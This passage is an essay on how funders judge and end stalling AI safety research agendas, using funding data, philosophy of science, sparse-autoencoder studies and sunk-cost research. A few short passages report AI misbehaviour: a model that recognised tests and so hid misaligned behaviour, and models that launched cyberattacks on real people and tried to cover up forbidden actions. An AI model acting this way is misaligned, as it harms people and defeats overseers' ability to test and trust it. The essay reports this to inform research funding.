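# When funders should rescue or wind down stalling AI safety research agendas

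## Research agendas, their funders and the choices open to them

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Researchers organise much of this work into research agendas, each a set of projects that share a problem, a method and an account of how success would help. Some agendas grow for years, while others stall, meaning they no longer produce results that even their supporters would count as progress. Funders of a stalled agenda must decide whether to put in more money, keep it going on very little, or end it.

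### What counts as an agenda

Interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside neural networks, is a field. Its researchers share a subject but disagree about methods and about what understanding would be useful for. Work on sparse autoencoders, a tool described below, is one agenda within that field. Training one autoencoder on one model is a project, with a start, an end and a budget. Whether networks store concepts in the form the tool relies on is an open question, and it could stay open long after everyone had stopped using the tool. Anthropic, the AI company where much of this work took place, is an organisation that runs several agendas at once.

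A research agenda can continue after the organisation where it began has closed. In 2018 Allan Dafoe published a research agenda on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The group that formed around it became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021, and the centre's work continued after Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley carried on after its leaders gave up in 2020 on a largely unpublished line of research they had begun three years earlier. MIRI later ended its agent foundations team as well.

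Funders fund organisations and individuals, usually for projects, but a judgement that something has stalled is about the agenda. A foundation can therefore drop a grantee while the agenda continues to do well elsewhere, or keep funding an organisation whose original agenda is dead.

### Four examples

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed reasoning is, meant to help with AI alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims people intend). A typical problem is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Supporters hope that clear answers would let people state what they want from a powerful system precisely enough to check a design against it.

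A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into many separate, more readable features. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder expresses their activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. If the features accurately reflect how the model works, an overseer could look for deception inside the model without having to trust its answers.

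Debate is a proposed way to supervise a stronger AI by having two AIs argue before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put it forward at OpenAI in 2018. It depends on the assumption that skilled debaters find a true claim easier to defend than a false one, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still pick the right side.

In mathematically guaranteed safe AI, designers write down a model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. They use a system's output only if it comes with a proof, or a calculated bound on the chance of harm, that a separate verifier can check. It is hard to write a model good enough for the proof to apply to the real world.

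Agent foundations research mainly needs funders to pay salaries, while work on sparse autoencoders also needs computing power and access to the internals of large models.

### The four choices and who makes them

A funder can continue a stalled agenda by renewing its funding at about the present level, which also tends to happen when nobody makes a decision. Rescue funding is a large, concentrated grant meant to make the agenda big enough to progress. A $160 million grant to a single recipient, Resolution, suggests how large such grants can now be. Maintenance funding is a small, steady payment that keeps a dormant agenda ready to restart. A wind-down is a planned end to funding, with notice, final grants, and provision for people and records. Letting a grant lapse in silence does not count as a wind-down here.

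Grants often fall between rescuing an agenda and winding it down. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives new grantmakers several options, including paying for only part of a grantee's work, promising more money if the team reaches certain milestones, and funding the same team for a different project. The last option lets a funder wind down the agenda while still supporting the people who worked on it.

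Foundations make many of these decisions. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger said that philanthropy's proper place is in causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor a market behind them. Because a foundation does not answer to voters or customers, it can stay with an unfashionable agenda for a decade, but nobody outside forces it to stop.

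Foundation staff have little time and have lately preferred new projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, sorted his teams' grants into incoming proposals, renewals "with a special focus on ambitiously scaling-up the best performers", and new organisations for which the staff recruit a founder. Coefficient has shifted effort towards the new organisations and closed a request for proposals to make room. Through *Project Tailwind*, it invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A stalled agenda already has owners and has no recent success to scale up, so it fits these priorities poorly. Ending support is also unpleasant. 80,000 Hours reports that grantmakers tried to tell a grantee that things were going badly, but the grantee was still shocked when the grant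 was not renewed.

Public bodies, the second kind of funder, include Britain's AI Security Institute and ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Officials answer to ministers and work within fixed-term budgets, which makes it easier to announce an end date but harder to arrange a quick rescue. Berger told Smith that governments will not move as fast as philanthropy here, and that state safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. An agenda run inside such an institute can therefore lose its researchers even while it still has funding.

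Inside AI companies, research leaders allocate staff and compute instead of grants. They can change course within weeks, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did in March 2025 when it lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. They also see unreleased models, so they may learn before outsiders that a method has stopped working. But safety agendas compete with products for the same engineers and chips, and work that helps with the current model wins support more easily than work that might become useful in five years. Companies also give outsiders some help. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lets researchers apply for up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own service for safety work on open-weight models. These credits help teams that are short of compute, but not teams that cannot pay their staff.

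In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) made a complaint that applies to all of these, writing that job and funding incentives are "biased against research ambition". Braun also thanked those who had taken on ambitious directions that did not work out. If Braun is right, the agendas most likely to stall are also the ones researchers had the least incentive to start.

### The money in late 2026

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, by 80,000 Hours' count. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and for 2026 it planned more than $1 billion. The same guide puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. (80,000 Hours gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.)

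*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than half, across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. By September it was on track to direct $2 billion in 2026. The money no longer comes from only one couple. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), the university's centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total.

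Coefficient is the largest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies, but the size of its lead is uncertain. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) suggest that the gap has narrowed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans $20–40 million for the year and Macroscopic Ventures about $100 million. Longview Philanthropy's published total rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, a pace of roughly $350 million a year. On those numbers, Coefficient supplies about two thirds of what the four give together. This rough estimate leaves out governments and smaller foundations, and it treats all of Longview's total as AI safety money. Still, for most agendas a refusal from Coefficient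 remains close to decisive.

Much larger sums may follow. Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners pay out a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion. Both listings were still pending when Berger spoke. Stan (2026) rightly stressed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the figure was a projection, not a commitment. It also covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare. If a twentieth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice Coefficient's AI budget for 2026.

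Anthropic has since gone public, listing on 19 November 2026 and raising $81.3 billion, the most of any company in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a good part of the new money is intended for donation but not yet available.

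The value of the founders' pledge also moves with the share price. Anthropic's shares touched $114.99 on their first day and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The pledge was worth about $155 billion at the peak and $131 billion at the close. The $24 billion difference is nearly five times 80,000 Hours' upper estimate of all philanthropic spending on AI safety so far.

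A week later, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how exposed safety funders would be. One commenter relayed an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. An 80% fall from the offer price would cut the founders' pledge to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that much of the wealth of older donors, including Moskovitz, also depends on AI. If so, the usual remedy of finding a second funder would help less than it seems to.

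Another commenter argued that if AI companies crash, AI progress has probably slowed, which makes safety funding less valuable. That holds for some crashes, but Chen described one in which a government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a rival's system. The funding would then be lost even though the danger remained. For a stalled agenda, this risk mainly affects maintenance funding, because a crash could interrupt ten promised annual payments but can't undo a rescue grant that has already been spent. A foundation that wants to keep an agenda dormant for years therefore has reason to set the money aside early, in something other than AI shares.

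### What stays scarce

Even if the shares hold their value and the donors give, someone has to judge the agendas, and few people do that work. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number of AI safety grantmakers in the world at perhaps 30 to 60. If they divided $1 billion a year evenly, each would handle between $17 million and $33 million. Muehlhauser wrote that a new hire at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

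In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander questioned that account. He named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why a funder with money to spare had not funded them. Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons. A group may be trying to diversify its income. It may be doing useful work that still falls below Coefficient's bar, which 80,000 Hours describes as helping people 2,000 times as much per dollar as a gift to someone earning $50,000. Or it may be in a queue because nobody has had time to review its renewal. Agendas that have quietly stalled can wait in that queue too, and a funder short of time may renew one based on an old judgement.

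Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and 50 are grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should manage more than that. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that much of the job is bringing new people into the field, which the ratio doesn't count. Abramovitch was unpersuaded and answered that if money is plentiful and capable people are few, perhaps some grantmakers should do research instead. Both sides take talent to be the scarce resource, but they disagree about how much of it should go to grantmaking rather than research.

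One grantmaker cannot easily stand in for another. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, an account of the work at Coefficient, credits a single specialist with opening up its grants in theory and interpretability and funding dozens of projects in those areas. An agenda in a subject without such a specialist may get no informed verdict.

Researchers' time is a larger loss than money when an agenda stalls. If the agenda uses $10 million and a year of twenty people's work, a billionaire can replace the money, but nobody can give those people the year back. Replying to Braun, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, judged that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks in detail, had probably been bad for AI safety overall "because of opportunity cost of people who worked on it". Shlegeris leads work on a competing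 approach, and many in interpretability would dispute his verdict. But even if he is wrong about interpretability, he is right to count what its researchers could have done instead.

Many funders also think time is short. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of the leading AI companies expected AI research to become fully automated within a year or two. A funder who shares that expectation will see little value in a rescue that needs four years to show results, even if money is plentiful.

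## How to tell a stalled agenda from a slow one

An agenda that has gone quiet may be slow, starved, refuted or overtaken, and these look much the same from outside. A slow agenda is sound, but its problems are hard and results come rarely. A starved agenda lacks money, staff or compute. A refuted agenda rests on an assumption that has turned out false or a method that doesn't work. An agenda is overtaken when someone else solves its problem, or when the problem changes so much that a solution would no longer help. For example, one way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If future models do most of their thinking without writing it down, even excellent work on reading that text will lose much of its value.

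More money greatly helps an underfunded agenda but doesn't help a refuted one, while a slow agenda mostly needs time. These conditions can also combine or cause one another. For example, if a funder suspects that an agenda is refuted and cuts its budget, output falls, and the drop then looks like confirmation of the suspicion.

### Which signs to trust

The number of papers is a poor guide to whether an agenda has stalled. A theory group may publish little for years while it works on one hard problem, and an underfunded group publishes little because it has few people. An agenda can also be stuck while it publishes a lot. In 2024, research on sparse autoencoders produced many papers and steadily better scores, but one of the leading teams thought it had learned little that year about whether the tool was useful, as described below.

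Other signs carry more information, though each has an innocent explanation that a funder should check first.

| What a funder observes | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction that supporters made in advance fails | Refuted | The test suited the method badly |
| Supporters redefine the goal after each setback | Refuted | They have learned which goal is within reach |
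| No new researchers join | Refuted or overtaken | Nobody is paying for posts |
| Nobody outside the agenda uses its results | Refuted or overtaken | The results are groundwork for a later step |

A large funder should be especially careful with the third sign, a lack of new entrants. Few people will enter a line of work after its main funder has left, so a funder that leaves and then cites the lack of entrants is treating a result of its own decision as new evidence.

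Starvation is easier to check than the other conditions because an underfunded team can usually name the experiments it would run next, what each would cost and what it expects to find. If a team asks for more money but can't say how it would spend it, lack of money is probably not its main problem. The funder can also pay for one of the experiments and see whether the result matches the team's prediction.

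### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing time limit

Philosophers of science argued over a similar question around 1970. Imre Lakatos held that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions its supporters won't give up and a surrounding belt of secondary assumptions they adjust when observations go against them. He considered such adjustments legitimate. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

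Lakatos called a research programme progressive as long as its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating when its supporters only explain facts after chance or a rival programme has uncovered them. Astronomers had found Neptune by proposing an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit. When Mercury's orbit also departed from their predictions, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

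AI safety agendas often aim to produce tools as well as establish facts, so the test must be adapted. A progressive agenda lets its supporters do things they predicted they would be able to do. If they keep finding new reasons why the last failure didn't matter, the agenda is degenerating.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected in "Consolations for the Specialist" (1970) that this standard has no practical force without a time limit. A programme that looks degenerate may be at the start of a long recovery, and if waiting a year is reasonable, it is hard to say why waiting another is not. An example from chemistry supports his objection. William Prout suggested in 1815 that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for a century, until chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with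 weights close to 35 and 37.

Lakatos replied in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" (1971). He set no time limit, and accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, provided the scientist admits its poor record and the risk. But he wrote that journal editors should reject such a programme's papers, and that "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." Feyerabend was not convinced that this left any real constraint, and dedicated *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist".

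The reply moves Feyerabend's problem from the scientist to the foundation, which still has to decide how long to tolerate poor results. It also works better for cheap research than for expensive research. Prout's idea could survive a century of neglect because it needed no funding to be remembered. An agenda that needs large models and a team of engineers can't recover once every foundation has refused it, and its lack of progress would then seem to justify the refusal. Lakatos's advice is most persuasive when a progressive rival is working on the same problem and could use the money. A poor record is a weaker reason to stop funding an agenda that has no rival.

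### How much silence should count

A funder can partly answer Feyerabend with probability theory. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that an agenda is viable, that a viable agenda has a 20% chance each year of producing a decisive result, and that an unviable one never will. The chance that a viable agenda produces no decisive result in three years is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, while an unviable one is certain to produce none. By Bayes' rule, after three years without a decisive result, the chance that the agenda is viable is 0.51 / (0.51 + 1), or 34%.

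Now suppose a viable agenda has only a 5% chance of yielding a decisive result each year. It would go three years without one 86% of the time, so three years without a result lowers the estimated probability that the agenda is viable only to 46%. After ten years without a result, the estimate is 37%, compared with 10% for the first agenda. The right time limit therefore depends on how often a viable agenda would have produced decisive results with the people and money it actually had. If a staff shortage cut the yearly chance from 20% to 5%, the funder should use 5%.

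Supporters of a quiet agenda will be tempted to say afterwards that they never expected quick results, so funders should ask when the grant begins how likely a decisive result is each year if the agenda is viable. Claiming a low rate also weakens the supporters' case to a funder who thinks AI will transform the world in less than five years. At 5% a year, even an agenda known to be viable has only a 23% chance of a decisive result within five years.

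A funder can learn more from one good test than from years of waiting. If a viable agenda would pass a test 80% of the time and an unviable one 20% of the time, a single failure lowers the estimated chance that the agenda is viable from 50% to 20%. If a viable agenda had a 20% chance of producing a result each year and an unviable one had none, it would take about six years without results to lower the estimate as much. If the yearly chance were 5%, it would take about 27 years. These numbers are invented, and the hardest one to estimate in practice is how often a viable agenda would pass the test. Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders led to a dispute over that question.

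### DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

By early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of its effort on sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild the model's activity from a small number of features. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could compete with simpler methods on a practical task.

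The team chose to test whether a probe could detect that a user wants something harmful. The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to find one direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a probe can use everything in that activity, including accidental differences between the examples. The team predicted that a probe restricted to one or a few autoencoder features would detect harmful intent rather than those accidental differences, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

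The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with harmless ones from another, Alpaca. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (wording designed to stop a model from refusing) to some harmful prompts. They also added instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text, that made some alarming prompts innocent. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. A further 3,850 came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the probes' training data. The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's openly published Gemma 2.

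The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Probes that used about five or more features came close to the linear probe but lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

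The team also checked whether the comparison was unfair. Its existing autoencoders had not been trained on real chat replies, so it trained them further on chat data, which helped but did not close the gap. Part of the problem was that an autoencoder loses information when it reconstructs the model's activity. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored up to 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

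The autoencoders did prove useful in one way, because their features exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. The researchers pointed out that removing these differences also helped the linear probe, which biased the comparison slightly against the autoencoders. They added that other researchers had found such flaws with simpler methods.

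Smith and colleagues at DeepMind called the probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of course. They also considered other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour. Most of the clear successes they knew of were in narrow settings. Anthropic researchers had found that autoencoders were slightly better than linear probes at detecting misuse of biology, but the DeepMind team thought a different kind of probe might do as well.

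The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and judged that the field had somewhat overinvested in them, but it did not declare them useless. It said it might return to them if someone made progress on the core problems, named one recent design that had reduced two known faults, and later released new autoencoders for others to use. The researchers wrote that it was "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so they could not say whether the agenda was refuted or only immature. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case no autoencoder would find one, or the concept might be there and the autoencoders might have missed it.

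### Did the tests isolate the tool?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiments had tested. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. The experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is a separate question from how well an autoencoder finds those concepts. He also did not count a linear probe used purely as a classifier as interpretability, since nobody needs to understand the direction it finds. The probe's success would then be evidence against the need for interpretability in general more than against autoencoders in particular.

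Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the features and chooses which ones the classifier should ignore. He had used this approach, without any data labelled by gender, to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions. But he reported that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made his success less impressive.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that several failed applications, the known faults of autoencoders and the scarcity of good uses had together changed his mind. If the tool were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". The team had conceded that it had become much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

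Marks thinks a viable agenda would often have failed this test. In the invented example, if a viable agenda would pass 30% of the time and an unviable one 20%, a failure lowers the estimated chance that the agenda is viable only from 50% to 47%. His objection greatly weakens the probing result as evidence about autoencoders. It weakens Nanda's wider case less, because one badly chosen task would not explain poor results on several others unless the field chose those badly too, and Marks thought it had often chosen badly.

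Many people had valued autoencoders as a step towards a complete and accurate inventory of what goes on inside a model, which an overseer could use to confirm that nothing dangerous was there. Marks agreed with Nanda that these people should lower their hopes considerably. But Marks had only ever wanted a rough tool for grouping a model's activity, and autoencoders still worked for that. The same technique therefore served two agendas that differed on how success would help, and the evidence was much worse for the one that sought a complete inventory.

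### The pragmatic pivot and the case for the larger aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, announcing that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving problems that seemed important for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. Under the new approach, each project should have a proxy task, a measurable job on today's models that tracks the real goal, and researchers should try the simplest methods first.

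The team was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores for accuracy and sparsity, and in hindsight could not say what a better score meant. More capable models had also made it possible to study new questions by experiment. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic partly suppressed this awareness by taking the difference in the model's internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracting it. Misaligned behaviour then reappeared at about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

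In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that autoencoders were "pretty great" when researchers did not know what was going on and wanted ideas, but that simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team claimed only that one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, not that ambitious work should stop. One of its stated assumptions was that work should pay off within about ten years. Some of its deadlines are much shorter, which matters to a funder who adopts its methods. The team aims to give open-ended exploration two weeks before looking for a proxy task to check it. That is sensible for a project that should show some result within days. But an agenda with a 20% chance of a decisive result each year has less than a 1% chance of one in any two weeks, so two weeks without one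 is almost no evidence that the agenda has stalled.

Some critics reject judging basic research by its expected uses. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggested imagining Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The example is a fair warning against demanding a plan from every theorist. But funders can't use the lack of a plan to identify promising theorists, because most failed research lacks one too.

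*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that looking inside a model takes more work than studying its behaviour from outside, yet the pragmatic approach judges both on the same measures. The interpretability work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding of the model. If understanding is useful only once it is nearly complete, repeated short-term comparisons would end the work too early. DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to discover a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model.

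The ambitious aim also appeals because success could be valuable enough to justify trying even if the odds are poor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work inside before they become overwhelmingly powerful. That understanding could reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

The ambitious work has also continued. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, examines an obstacle to reading a network as one reads a computer program. The study starts from superposition, the idea that networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Autoencoders are designed to undo this packing, but even with a perfect list of features, some of the connections between features would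 be meaningless by-products of the packing.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now claims, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. He retrained a well-known image model with ordinary improvements to its design and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. From early checks of a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of what he counts as separate neuron responses have one main function. A project he started in 2023 had found under 2% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

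Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, so Goodfire stands to gain a good deal if the claim is accepted. But others can check it, because the models are available. If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were designed to solve a problem that barely existed, and the aim of understanding whole networks looks more achievable than it has for years. A funder who had given up on that aim because the method failed would have made a mistake.

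### Leaving because something else is urgent

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar move for different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had long tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think.

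Lindsey's main reason is that Anthropic now needs interpretability for everyday safety work. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Models have also misbehaved seriously, for example by launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

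The two announcements give an outside funder different evidence, though both describe a leading team moving away from the same aim. DeepMind's team said the ambitious work had disappointed it, which is evidence about the agenda. Anthropic's explanation is mostly about the value of its researchers' time on other things, and someone who thought the long-term agenda was healthy could have made the same decision. Companies don't always publish all their reasons, and a team doing well on its original aim might have found it harder to leave. Still, if present need is the main reason, Anthropic's shift is weak evidence against the long-term work. It may also leave that work more neglected, and so more worth an outside funder's money.

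### How well can anyone judge?

These distinctions are useful only if somebody can apply them, and there is little direct evidence on how well experts judge safety research. The best evidence comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), who had to find out how much experienced people agree before they could build *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well AI models choose between research proposals.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, drawn mostly from real proposals by people. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed the three proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers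 in the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed on 49% of all judgements, so discussion on its own did not help. Agreement after discussion was higher, at 68%, among judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence, but those were fewer than one in five. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text.

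Baig and colleagues limited the benchmark to judgements in which a confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, and almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

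A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The timetable supports this, since researchers had 90 minutes alone with 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A grantmaker deciding whether to end an agenda would take far longer. The proposals were also new, with no results to examine. The study measures only whether experts agree, and experts can agree and be wrong. Still, it gives a funder good reason to distrust one adviser's quick opinion, and more reason to listen when several confident advisers independently see a large difference.

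*rTaste* (2026), a study of AI research agents, found that the agents were better at proposing experiments than at judging their own proposals. It also notes that carrying out an idea can change people's opinion of it, which is a reason to pay for a small trial, when one is possible, before making a final decision. DeepMind's probing study was such a trial, and even its critics learned something from it. Agent foundations has few comparable experiments, so its funders have to rely much more on the opinions of people who may agree with each other little more often than chance.

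## Sunk costs, and the errors of stopping too late or too early

Funders who judge an agenda's prospects correctly can still decide badly if they let past spending sway them. A sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. The sunk-cost error is to treat such spending as a reason to continue. For example, a foundation might renew a grant to avoid "wasting" the $8 million it has already paid, even though that money is gone whether or not it renews.

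Past spending still matters if it lowers the cost of finishing. Suppose an agenda has used $8 million and needs another $2 million for a decisive test. The funder puts the chance of success at 30% and would pay $10 million for a success. Continuing has an expected value of $3 million and costs $2 million, so the funder should continue. If the chance were 10%, the expected value would be only $1 million, and the funder should stop. Neither calculation includes the $8 million. But that money may have paid for software, trained staff and earlier results, without which the test would cost $10 million instead of $2 million. Past spending can therefore make an agenda worth finishing even if the funder should not have started it.

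Earlier results also raise or lower the odds that an agenda will succeed. A grantmaker who says "we are too far in to stop" may mean that little work remains, which is a good reason to continue, or only that a lot of money has already been spent, which isn't a good reason.

### The classic experiments

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the error on theatregoers. They sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at the Ohio University Theater's ticket window, randomly charging each the full $15 or giving a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets each on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. All the tickets gave the same right to attend, so the price already paid should have made no difference. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

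This famous result is fragile because each group had fewer than 20 people and the early difference only just passed a one-sided significance test. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) adds that buyers may have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays.

Arkes and Blumer also gave students a choice closer to a research funder's. The students imagined running an airline that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish the project. Only 10 of 60 other students would have spent their last $1 million to start developing such a plane.

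One problem is that $1 million finishes a $10 million plane in one version but buys a whole, presumably inferior, plane in the other. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked another group about starting a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But that group would have had to spend ten times as much as the students deciding whether to finish one. Some of the students who wanted to finish may have been thinking, reasonably, about how little was left to pay.

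Their finding that past spending raised estimates of success should worry funders more. Students gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average when they read that the company had already invested, and 34% when they read that it had not. A funder could thus leave past spending out of the calculation and still make the error, because the spending has already raised the estimate of success.

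In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) tested how personal responsibility for a funding decision affects later funding. Business students read about a struggling company and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. They then learned how each division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions. Other students read that someone else had made the first choice. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their original division about $13 million (64.8%) of the new money if it had done badly and about $9 million (46.0%) if it had done well. The tendency to give more to a division that had done badly was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

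Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, objected that the students in Staw's experiment could not work out the return on either investment. The experiment therefore showed that people treated failing and successful choices differently, but not that anyone had chosen wrongly. A funder might likewise have good reason to think a struggling project needs more money than a healthy one.

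### How well the effect has held up

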